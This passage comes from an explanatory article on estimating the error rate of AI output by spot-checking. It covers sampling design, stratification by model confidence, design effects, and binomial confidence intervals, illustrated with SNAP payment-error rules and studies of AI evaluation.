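Both groups wanted the AI to do better than the nurse on both counts, and the answers for the other two situations followed a similar pattern. The public's demand for no missed emergencies is the hardest to meet, and no sample can prove that a system meets it. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson points out that it's easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease by having it say that everyone is sick. The survey ruled out such an AI by also asking about unnecessary referrals.

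More than half of each sample didn't reply, and those who did may have had stronger opinions. More importantly, respondents could tick a box for extra accuracy without having to say what they would give up for it, such as a shorter wait or a place in a clinic. Other research also finds a wide spread of views. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interviews and similar studies, reports that some people wanted AI to work "flawlessly", while researchers were suspicious of tools that seemed too accurate.

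### Whether AI should have to do better than people

One decent reason for a stricter standard is that an AI can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Lenskjold and colleagues note that most approved medical AI is "locked", so it gives the same answer for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one and can't learn from its errors. Radiologists miss different things, so a second radiologist will catch some of what the first one missed, but running the same locked program again won't catch anything more. If many hospitals buy the program, patients at all of them are exposed to the same flaw.

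It can also be unclear who is responsible for an AI's mistake. If a nurse wrongly sends a patient home, the hospital knows who made the decision and can ask why, but if an AI does it, the developer, the hospital that installed it and the clinician who relied on it can each blame the others. People who expect trouble getting redress may reasonably ask for fewer errors.

The argument against a strict standard is that it can keep out a tool that is better than what patients have now. Suppose an AI refers 90 of 100 chest-pain emergencies and 50 of 100 patients who don't need it. Both groups in the Swedish survey would reject it for missing too many emergencies. But the nurse it would have replaced would miss six more of the 100 emergencies and needlessly refer 16 more of the 100 patients who don't need it. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* also points out that even modest accuracy can be useful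 if it saves staff time or brings care to people who wouldn't otherwise get it.

The case against a stricter limit for AI than for people seems stronger where somebody has measured both error rates. A lower average limit is a clumsy way to deal with repeated errors, since an AI can have a very low average and still fail every time on one kind of patient. It would be better to look for those patients and set a limit for them. Where responsibility is unclear, people need to agree before the tool is in use on who will answer for its mistakes. A stricter limit makes more sense at the start, when few people have used the tool and its worst failures may not have shown up yet.

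### A limit fixed by law

A law or contract can settle what the maximum error rate is, but a great deal still depends on how the rule works. One example is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food, although most of its errors have nothing to do with AI. State offices decide who qualifies and how much they get. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, but under *Public Law 119–21* (2025) a state's share of the cost will depend on its payment error rate.

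| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The charges start in fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. But on 6 December 2026, leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released a draft farm bill that would postpone them to fiscal 2030 (Higham, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, 2026). The conservative House Freedom Caucus opposes the delay, according to Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026).

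The section of the law that sets the 6% limit doesn't explain the choice, and most states are well above it. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, according to the agriculture department (USDA, 2026). Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) counts only nine states below 6%. Some states could owe more than a billion dollars a year, according to Chohlas-Wood's *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026).

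Because so much money depends on the error rate, the definition of an error matters. State auditors review a random sample of SNAP cases, about 1,000 per state each year according to APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), and federal auditors recheck some of them. The error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the total paid. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) explain in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* that differences of $58 or less don't count. Wrongly turning away a family that qualifies doesn't count either. A state can therefore lower its rate by rejecting doubtful applicants, even if many of them are eligible.

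Corinth (2026), in *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing*, reports concern that states are already responding in this way, given a 9.9% fall in the number of households on the programme between June 2025 and April 2026. But the same law tightened work requirements, so the fall doesn't prove that they are.

The measurement is also too imprecise to place states reliably in the bands. Bauer and Schanzenbach put the typical 95% confidence interval at about 4.4 percentage points wide, more than twice the width of the 2-point bands. Illinois had an estimated rate of 9.91% in fiscal 2023. They calculate that another sample of the same kind would have had a 51% chance of putting the state in the 10% band and a 46% chance of putting it in the 15% band.

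The trouble arises because the U.S. Code requires using the single best estimate. An older SNAP penalty, still in force, uses the lower end of the confidence interval instead, and applies only if that figure is more than 105% of the national rate two years in a row. This makes it less likely that a state is penalized because of sampling error. Any contract for AI work involves the same choice. Suppose the editor's contract allows 5% of summaries to be wrong. One bad summary in 50 gives an estimate of 2%, so the batch passes if the contract uses the estimate. If the supplier has to show that the rate is below 5%, the batch fails, because the interval extends to 10.5%. A contract that says only "no more than 5% errors" could be read either way.

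Sharp cut-offs also create odd incentives. A state that cuts its error rate from 6.1% to 5.9% saves 5% of its benefit bill, while one that cuts it from 9.9% to 8.1% saves nothing. The law also lets states with rates of about 13.3% or more start paying later. Hawaii cut its rate from 20.94% to 6.68% and so faced more than $30 million in potential charges that it could have avoided by keeping its rate high (Cato Institute, 2026).

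### Separate limits for serious errors

The SNAP error rate combines overpayments, which cost taxpayers money, with underpayments, which leave poor families with less to eat. Of the 10.62%, overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points and underpayments 1.33, according to CBPP (2026), a progressive research group. If a state with those rates halved its overpayments but doubled its underpayments, its overall rate would fall to 7.3% and the state would look successful.

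The editor has the same problem with summaries. Suppose a misspelt name takes the client an hour to sort out, and a wrong deadline takes ten hours. A batch with 40 misspelt names has an error rate of 2% and takes the client 40 hours to sort out, while a batch with ten wrong deadlines has an error rate of 0.5% but takes 100 hours. Any single limit between those two rates would reject the less harmful batch and accept the more harmful one.

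Separate limits solve this. With the same 5 minutes to check each item and 10 to repair an error, the break-even rate is about 0.85% for critical errors that waste ten hours and 10% for minor errors that waste one hour. The editor's 50 summaries in the earlier example contained one critical error and four misspelt names, so the batch fails the critical limit and passes the minor one, though 50 summaries are too few to be sure of either result.

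The two limits aren't completely independent, because someone reading a summary looks for both kinds of error at once. If 0.8% of summaries have a critical error and 9% have a minor one, the batch is within both limits, but the first minute of checking still saves nearly two minutes on average. It's safer to add up the expected savings from all classes of error before deciding a batch can go unchecked.

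Some kinds of document may need their own error limit too. If all 40 wrong summaries in the batch come from its 100 handwritten documents, a client who sends only handwritten documents faces a 40% error rate.

For some errors, such as giving a patient the wrong drug, people may refuse to accept any rate above zero. That means checking every item, or not using the AI for that job.

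## Choosing which items to check

The editor drew the 50 summaries at random, so the 2% found wrong is a fair estimate for all 2,000. Most people who check AI work read whatever comes first or stands out. Drawing at random takes only a few minutes longer once they have a complete list of the items.

### Listing the batch and drawing from it

An item that isn't on the list can't get into the sample. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022) requires auditors to get evidence that the list is complete before they pick a sample, and to give every item a chance of selection. The editor can check for missing items by comparing the number of summaries in the folder with the number of documents sent to the AI. If 2,060 documents went in and 2,000 summaries came out, the AI may have failed on the 60 hardest documents, and a sample from the folder won't show those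 failures.

The editor can draw the sample in a spreadsheet by giving each summary a random number, sorting the list by that number and reading the top 50. If 50 is too few, the editor can read the next 150 on the list. The combined sample of 200 is still random, provided the editor doesn't stop as soon as the result looks good. Taking every 40th summary from a random starting point usually works too. It fails if the list has a repeating pattern, for example if documents arrive in bundles of 40 with a long report at the front of each, because the sample would then contain only long reports or none.

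After drawing the sample, the editor has to avoid replacing a summary just because its original is missing, since the items that are hard to check may be the ones the AI got wrong. The auditing standard allows a replacement only when the check doesn't apply to the item, as with a properly cancelled cheque. If the paperwork is lost and no other test will do, the auditor must count the item as an error. Reporting two rates, as the editor did for the unreadable scans, is less harsh and still better than replacing the item.

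### What goes wrong with the usual shortcuts

Checking only the first 50 summaries can be misleading even if the AI didn't start with the easy documents. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* warns against samples of consecutive items, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere in the list. The first 50 might all come from one client, or predate a change to the AI's instructions.

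Checking only the summaries of short documents saves time but biases the estimated error rate. Suppose half the summaries are of short documents, and 1% of those are wrong, compared with 3% of the summaries of long documents. The true error rate is 2%, but an editor who checks only the summaries of short documents will get an estimate of about 1%, however many they check.

Picking by eye isn't random either, even when people try to be fair. Journal of Accountancy's *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (2001) describes an experiment in which 142 accounting students chose items from simulated inventory bins and sets of vouchers without following any system. The size and location of the items influenced what they picked. Some experts had suggested doubling the sample to compensate, but larger samples were just as biased.

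Picking the summaries that look odd usually makes the error rate seem too high, because odd-looking work is more likely to be wrong. Ratings from clients have a similar problem, because clients choose which items to rate. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 summaries are wrong. Clients complain about one wrong summary in five, and click "thumbs up" on one good summary in 50. The editor will receive 8 complaints and about 39 thumbs up, which looks like an error rate of 17% when the true rate is 2%. If clients rarely notice errors, their ratings could easily make the error rate seem too low instead.

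This can be corrected, but only roughly. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a statistical model that requires a rough estimate of how often users give a thumbs up and how much more often they give a thumbs down. In tests with simulated feedback, it came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality. That might be enough to tell a good system from a poor one, but not a 2% error rate from a 5% one.

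### Hard cases and representative cases

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows how much the choice of items can change a result. The study asked six AI models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then followed up with various prompts. An automatic scorer flagged any response that made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. Crayton measured the scorer's precision, meaning the share of its flags that were right, in two separate audits. These are the results for responses to a neutral prompt that asked the model to reconsider:

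| Audit | Responses checked | Precision | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 81 | .667 | .454 to .828 |
| Representative cases | 48 | .958 (23 of 24 flags) | .798 to .993 |

The two figures are 29 points apart, but they describe the same scorer under the same condition, and only the sample was different. Somebody who saw the first figure in one month's report and the second in the next would probably think the scorer had improved. For the hard audit, Crayton deliberately took more responses to prompts that put pressure on the model, and more of the ambiguous responses that the scorer's rules had passed to an AI judge. The representative audit included eight responses from each model in each condition.

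In all six conditions, precision was 7 to 33 points higher in the representative audit. The size of each gap is uncertain because the samples are small and many of the ranges overlap. The reference standard was another AI model's judgement, so the figures measure agreement with that model.

The hard audit was useful for finding mistakes. Across all conditions, the scorer disagreed with the reference on 110 of the 550 responses in the hard audit (20%), compared with 22 of 288 (8%) in the representative audit. Crayton recommends keeping the two kinds of sample separate, and didn't try to estimate an overall rate from the hard cases.

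### Sampling each part of the batch

A random sample can still miss a small group of items by chance. If the AI reported low confidence in 100 of the 2,000 summaries, a random sample of 50 will include two or three of those on average, but it has about a 7% chance of including none. *Stratified sampling* prevents this. The editor divides the batch into parts, called *strata*, draws a random sample from each, and weights each result by the size of its stratum.

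If *W* is a stratum's share of the batch and *r* is the share of its checked items that are wrong, the estimated error rate is

*W*₁*r*₁ + *W*₂*r*₂ + … for all the strata.

Suppose the editor sorts the summaries by the AI's stated confidence and checks 200 of them:

| AI's confidence | Summaries in the batch | Checked | Found wrong | Error rate | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,600 (80%) | 100 | 1 | 1% | 16 |
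| Medium | 300 (15%) | 50 | 2 | 4% | 12 |
| Low | 100 (5%) | 50 | 10 | 20% | 20 |
| All | 2,000 | 200 | 13 | 2.4% (weighted) | 48 |

The weighted rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.4%. Dividing the 13 errors by the 200 checks would give 6.5%, which is far too high, because 25% of the checks went to a stratum that makes up only 5% of the batch.

How precise the estimate is depends on how the editor divides the checks. If a stratum has *N* items and the editor checks *n* of them, it adds approximately

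*W*² × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*

to the variance, which is the average squared error of the estimate. The square root of the total variance is the typical error. Large strata matter most because *W* is squared, and so do strata with a mixture of right and wrong items, because *r*(1 − *r*) is largest when half are wrong. If the true rates are the ones in the table, the editor's estimate has a typical error of 0.88 percentage points. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of 1.03 points, and it would take about 260 checks to do as well as the stratified sample.

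Dividing the checks badly can lose far more than this. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of dividing checks in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using GPT-5.5's answers to thousands of multiple-choice exam questions. They had the answer key, so they knew that 80.54% of the answers were right. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, simulated 5,000 audits for each method, and measured how far the estimates were from the truth.

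With 200 answers marked right or wrong, the typical error was 4.56 points when each stratum got an equal number of checks, and 2.46 points when the checks were in proportion to stratum size. The formula for a plain random sample of 200 gives about 2.8 points. Stratifying with equal shares was therefore much worse than not stratifying, and only as precise as a plain random sample of about 75. The model had reported high confidence in most of its answers, so equal shares put too many checks in small strata that hardly affect the total.

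In theory, the best plan is Neyman allocation, which makes the number of checks in each stratum proportional to *W* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)), where *W* is the stratum's share of all items and *r* is its error rate. It would give the editor's strata about 123, 46 and 31 checks. But the rule requires knowing the error rates in advance. Choi and colleagues could look them up, and even then the estimate's typical error fell only to 2.41 points, from 2.46 with proportional sampling.

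They also describe a version that anyone can use, which starts with a pilot of about ten items per stratum and uses the results to divide up the remaining checks. Because the pilot results determine how many more items to check, errors found in the pilot have to be counted directly and not used to estimate errors among the other items. Suppose the editor's pilot finds 2 wrong among 10 low-confidence summaries, and a check of 20 more from the other 90 finds 4 wrong. The estimate for that stratum is 2 + 90 × 4/20, or 20 wrong summaries.

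A pilot of ten items helps little when errors are rare, because it will usually find no errors in a stratum whether the rate is 1% or 4%. Proportional sampling is the safer default. The editor can add checks to any stratum that needs its own error rate estimate, as long as each stratum is still weighted by its share of the batch.

### Using the AI's confidence when it is badly calibrated

An AI's stated confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Many models are poorly calibrated. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on questions with images and found that all were overconfident on average. The largest gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy was 59.6 percentage points.

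Poor calibration doesn't bias a stratified estimate, because the editor uses the confidence figures only to sort the summaries into strata. The weights come from counting the summaries in each stratum, and the error rates come from checking a sample of them. Suppose an AI claims 99% confidence in one group of answers and 95% in another, but only 90% of the first group and 60% of the second are right. The AI is overconfident about both groups, but the split is still useful because the second group's error rate is four times the first's.

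If the confidence figures are unrelated to accuracy, all the strata will have about the same error rate. Proportional sampling will then do about as well as a plain random sample, so the editor loses little by trying it.

It is a mistake to read only the low-confidence summaries and assume that the rest are fine. In the editor's example, an estimated 16 of the 48 wrong summaries are in the high-confidence stratum. That estimate is based on one error in 100 checks, so the true number could be much higher. Under the auditing standard, results from one stratum can't be used to draw conclusions about the others.

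### Looking for errors on purpose

To find and fix errors, the editor should look where errors are likely. In the example above, 50 low-confidence summaries yielded ten errors, while 100 high-confidence ones yielded one. The editor can still use these checks to estimate the overall error rate if each summary's chance of selection is known. Each high-confidence summary had a 1-in-16 chance, so a wrong one counts as 16 errors. A wrong medium-confidence summary counts as 6 and a wrong low-confidence one as 2. The estimated total is 1 × 16 + 2 × 6 + 10 × 2 = 48 errors, the same as before.

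Pinterest uses this method every day to measure the share of views on its platform that go to rule-breaking posts. A post's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from the company's safety models (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An AI model then labels each selected post, and Pinterest weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. Using the risk score made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times higher, depending on the policy, than sampling by views alone did.

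Every post that people saw that day has some chance of selection, even if it has no risk score. This is essential because weighting cannot represent items that could not be selected. *Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses similar weighting with an AI model that guides which items people label and improves with each new set of labels.

Targeting risky items too aggressively makes the overall estimate less precise. An item with a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 items if it is selected, so one unexpected error can change the estimate substantially. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. When they raised the score to the fourth power, which strongly favours the riskiest posts, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with moderate use. Making the risk score less accurate widened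 the interval by up to 63% but left the estimate almost unbiased.

Most editors won't want to track selection probabilities, and it is simpler to run two separate checks. The editor first draws a random sample from the whole batch and uses only that sample to calculate the error rate. The editor then picks out risky summaries and corrects any errors in them. If a summary turns up in both checks, its result still counts towards the random sample. Risky summaries have to stay in the pool for the random draw, or the error rate will describe only the safe ones.

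Errors in the random sample can also show where to look next. Under the auditing standard, if several errors share a feature, such as a location or a type of transaction, the auditor may check every item with that feature. If the editor's one bad summary came from misreading a table, it makes sense to check the other summaries of documents with tables. The error still counts in the rate, even if it looks like a fluke. Auditors may treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare" circumstances, and only after extra work gives them a high degree of certainty that the rest of the batch is unaffected.

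### Items that share a source

Clustered errors make a sample less informative, as with the 300 citations from only ten reports. The same can happen when several summaries come from one long document, or several answers from one prompt. The *design effect* measures how much this matters. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the standard formula:

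design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of items checked per source, or the average if it varies. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between sources. It is 0 if the source makes no difference and 1 if the items from each source are either all right or all wrong. Dividing the total number of items checked by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

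For example, *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI systems name individual people in their answers, collected 2,400 answers, an average of 20 per prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258, or 5.90. The 2,400 answers therefore gave only as much precision as about 407 independent ones.

The correlation varies enormously from one kind of work to another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it for two tests of AI models. It was about 0.037 for programming tasks from the same code repository, and about 0.74 for maths problems written from the same template. This table shows what 200 checked items would be worth at each of these values:

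| Items checked per source | Number of sources | ρ = 0.037 | ρ = 0.258 | ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 40 | 174 | 98 | 51 |
| 20 | 10 | 117 | 34 | 13 |

Qiu also measured the effect directly. A model's score on 100 maths problems typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The second figure is about 3.5 times the first, while the formula predicts a ratio of 2.8. The measured ratio is higher because the first kind of draw used 100 of the 250 available templates, which made its scores steadier than the formula assumes. The formula is only a rough guide when a sample includes a large share of the sources.

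The editor's 50 summaries don't need this correction, even if some share a source, because the editor drew each one separately from the whole batch and wants the error rate for that batch alone. The correction is necessary if the editor picks a few sources and then checks several summaries from each. It also matters for predicting how the AI will do on new sources, such as next month's clients.

A sample from a single source gives no information about how much sources differ, so the editor has to get ρ from earlier work or a pilot. Qiu suggests a pilot with several items from each of at least 15 sources.

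Checking several items per source can still be worthwhile if it saves enough time. Suppose it takes ten minutes to read an original and two minutes to mark each summary based on it. In four hours, the editor can check 20 summaries from 20 originals, or 60 summaries from 12 originals. With a correlation of 0.037, the 60 summaries give about as much information as 52 independent ones, so checking 60 is much better. With a correlation of 0.74, they give only about as much as 15, and the editor would learn more from the 20.

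## Working out the error rate from the sample

The editor found one bad summary in a sample of 50, which gave an estimated error rate of 2%. The 95% confidence interval ran from one bad summary to about 210 in the batch of 2,000. The different ways to calculate such an interval can disagree badly when the sample is small and contains few errors, and the best-known formula does worst in that case. They nearly agree when the sample contains plenty of errors.

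Many people skip this step. Klie and colleagues found that few papers on labelled data reported an error rate for the labels, and all of those that did gave a single figure with no interval.

### The textbook formula

Let *n* be the number of items checked and *p̂* the share found wrong, here 50 and 0.02. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate, and the textbook formula for it is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) ÷ *n*). The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

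- Standard error: √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 50) = 0.0198
- Margin: 1.96 × 0.0198 = 0.0388
- Interval: 0.02 ± 0.0388, or −1.9% to 5.9%

An error rate can't be negative, but the more serious problem is that the top of the range is too low. The range excludes a rate of 8%, even though a batch with 8% of its summaries wrong would produce a sample with this few errors about one time in 12.

The formula is unreliable here partly because the number of errors in a small sample of good work doesn't follow a bell curve. The number can't go below zero, and its distribution has a long upper tail. The formula also takes its standard error from the sample's own error rate, so a sample that happens to contain few errors produces both a low estimate and a narrow margin. If the editor had found no errors, the margin would have been zero and the interval 0% to 0%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*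 (2026) points out the same absurd result for an AI with a perfect test score.

Suppose the true rate is 2%. About 36% of random samples of 50 will contain no errors, and for those samples the formula gives an interval that misses the true rate. So its "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time. Checking 200 items raises that to about 91%. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) reports that the formula's upper limits are too low too often when the true rate is small, as it usually is in a spot-check of decent work.

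Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) concluded in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the common rules for when the formula is safe are misleading and "cannot be trusted". One such rule, often given in textbooks, requires at least five errors and five correct items.

### Wilson's interval

Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. It tests whether the sample would be surprising under each possible true rate *p*, and it calculates the standard error from *p* rather than from the error rate observed in the sample.

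Take a true rate of 10%. The standard error would be √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50), or 4.2 percentage points, and 1.96 of those is 8.3 points. The editor's 2% is 8 points away, so 10% stays in the interval. At 11% the permitted distance is 8.7 points and the editor's result is 9 points away, so 11% is out. The top of the interval must lie between the two. Solving for both ends gives, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

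- *z*²/*n*: 3.84 ÷ 50 = 0.0768, and half of that is 0.0384
- Centre: (0.02 + 0.0384) ÷ 1.0768 = 0.0542
- Margin: 1.96 × √(0.000392 + 0.000384) ÷ 1.0768 = 0.0507
- Interval: 0.0542 ± 0.0507, or about 0.4% to 10.5%

The centre is well above 2% because a sample with one error fits a somewhat higher rate more easily than a lower one.

The Agresti–Coull interval is a shortcut that adds two errors and two correct items to the sample, then applies the textbook formula. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) tested true rates from 1% to 99% and found that adding four items worked best for a 95% interval, better than Wilson's formula. The shortcut works less well when the error rate is low. The editor's adjusted count of 3 errors in 54 items would give an interval of −0.6% to 11.7%, although an error rate can't be negative. The US standards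 agency NIST notes that earlier versions of its statistics handbook used the name Agresti–Coull for what most statisticians call the Wilson method, so it's worth checking which one a piece of software calculates.

### The exact interval

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson's 1934 method uses the exact chance of each number of errors instead of approximating it with a bell curve. If the sample contains one error, the bottom of the 95% interval is the error rate at which the chance of finding one or more errors is 2.5%. The top is the rate at which the chance of finding one or none is 2.5%.

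If the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in 50 items is (1 − *p*)^50. The lower limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of finding at least one error, 1 − (1 − *p*)^50, equals 0.025. This gives *p* = 1 − 0.975^(1/50), or about 0.05%.

For the top, the editor has to solve

(1 − *p*)^50 + 50*p*(1 − *p*)^49 = 0.025

This has no neat solution, but trying values works. The left side is 0.034 when *p* is 10% and 0.021 when it is 11%, and it reaches 0.025 at about 10.6%. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.975, 2, 49) gives the answer directly. The interval is 0.05% to 10.6%. (The editor's range of one to 210 bad summaries comes from the same method, adjusted for a batch of 2,000.)

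Clopper and Pearson's interval contains the true error rate in at least 95% of random samples, whatever that rate is, but it's usually wider than it needs to be. Wilson's interval contains the true rate close to 95% of the time on average over all possible rates, but it can fall short at particular ones. If the true rate is 0.3%, for example, 14% of samples of 50 will contain at least one error. In those samples, Wilson's interval starts at 0.35% or higher and misses the true rate, so the method is right only 86% of the time.

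Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for small samples. Klie and colleagues prefer the exact method because they would rather check slightly too many items than too few. Wilson's interval seems the better choice for an editor who wants to know roughly how good the work is, and the exact method for a supplier who has to prove to a customer that the error rate is below some limit.

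### What a Bayesian interval adds

The methods so far use only the sample. A Bayesian calculation also needs a *prior*, which describes how likely each error rate seemed before the check. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After the check, the probabilities follow a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of errors plus one and the number of correct items plus one. Here the parameters are 2 and 50, and the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 0.5% to 10.4%.

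That range is almost the same as Wilson's interval, but given the prior, the editor can say there is a 95% probability that the true rate is in the range, or a 73% probability that the true rate is below 5%. The other methods don't support either statement.

The editor can also put earlier evidence into the prior. Suppose four of the 200 summaries checked last month were wrong. Adding those to this month's sample gives five errors in 250 summaries, and the interval narrows to between 0.9% and 4.6%. This works only if the AI and the documents are much the same as last month. If the supplier has changed the model since, the narrow interval could easily be wrong.

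Even a prior meant to be neutral has some influence on the interval when the sample contains only one error. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.2% to 9.0%. An editor who reports a Bayesian interval should therefore name the prior.

### How the methods do in simulations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the textbook formula for tests of language models. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using the bell curve for large samples. Many tests are now small because expert questions are expensive, and researchers often split the large ones into small sub-tasks. In a 20-question test of tool use, the formula gave some models error bars of zero width and others error bars that extended below 0% or above 100%.

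They then simulated 80,000 tests whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian one contained it about as often as they should at every size, and the exact interval was too wide.

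The 2.5-point shortfall that Bowyer and colleagues found is an average over all accuracies. The textbook formula is fine in the middle of the range. When the job site Indeed simulated a system with 70% accuracy, running it five times on each of 200 inputs, the formula's intervals contained the true accuracy 94.7% of the time. But spot-checkers mostly deal with low error rates, where the formula is at its worst. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which used samples of 20, the formula's intervals contained the true value 85.1% of the time on average and almost never at the extremes, while Wilson's interval averaged 95.3%.

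This table gives the results for the editor's sample. The last column is the share of random samples of 50 whose interval would contain the true rate if that rate were 2%.

| Method | 95% interval for one error in 50 | How often it would contain a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | −1.9% to 5.9% | 64% |
| Wilson | 0.4% to 10.5% | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0.05% to 10.6% | 98% |
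| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 0.5% to 10.4% | 92% |

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook formula is good enough for large samples, but they deliberately give no sample size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the circumstances. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse for large samples, so nobody needs to work out whether a sample is large enough for the formula.

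Another popular method, the *bootstrap*, doesn't solve the problem. It draws thousands of new samples from the checked items, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the error rate varies between them. For the editor's sample of 50 it gives 0% to 6%, which is about as bad as the textbook formula, and for a sample with no errors it gives 0% to 0%. It is more useful for complicated designs. Indeed recommends it for systems that give different answers to the same input, provided the resampling keeps all the runs of an input together.

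None of these intervals accounts for items that share a source. Qiu drew 100 maths problems from ten templates and found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. When the width was multiplied by the square root of the design effect, using a pilot to estimate the correlation between problems from the same template, the intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

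### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose the editor had checked 50 summaries and found no errors. The estimated error rate would be 0%, but the true rate could be higher, so an upper limit on it is more useful.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* items are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The editor looks for the rate at which a clean sample would be a one-in-20 event:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

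If an editor checks 50 items and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. If the true rate were higher, a sample of 50 with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time.

If a sample of *n* items contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate, *p*, is about 3 ÷ *n* when *p* is small. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, so *np* is about 3. This approximation is called the *rule of three*, for which Lijo cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It gives a limit of 6% for an error-free sample of 50.

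This is a *one-sided* limit, with all of the 5% risk on the upper side. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on that side, so its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/50), or 7.1%. Either is legitimate, but the editor should choose one before seeing the result and report which was used.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of error-free checks needed to show that the error rate is below a limit *p*: ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. The third column of this table gives the number needed if the editor allows one error in the sample.

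| To show a rate below | Checks needed with no errors | Checks needed if one is wrong | Time for the clean checks, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 10 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 50 hours |
| 0.85% | 352 | 558 | 59 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 499 hours |

The 0.85% is the break-even rate from the earlier example, in which a missed defect wastes ten hours. (The unrounded rate is 0.847%; a rate of exactly 0.85% would require 351 clean checks.) Lijo concludes that an AI's output should go unchecked only after hundreds of clean checks on the same kind of task, and that a leaderboard ranking is no substitute.

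The numbers apply if the editor decides beforehand how many items to check. They rise quickly as the limit on the error rate falls. A limit of one in a million, which some safety-critical software has to meet, would require about three million checks with no errors found.

An AI whose error rate is within the limit can easily fail this test. If the limit is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, the chance that all 299 summaries will be right is 0.995^299, or only 22%. To have a good chance of a clean sample, the AI needs an error rate far below the limit. With a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

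### How many items to check

If the aim is to estimate the rate, the editor can start from the margin of error that would be acceptable. Rearranging the textbook formula gives

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

where *m* is the margin and *p* is a guess at the error rate. For a rate of about 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02², or about 457 items.

In a finite batch the editor can check fewer, because every item checked is one less to be uncertain about. If *N* is the number of items in the batch, the reduced number is

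*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*)

For the batch of 2,000, the 457 falls to about 372.

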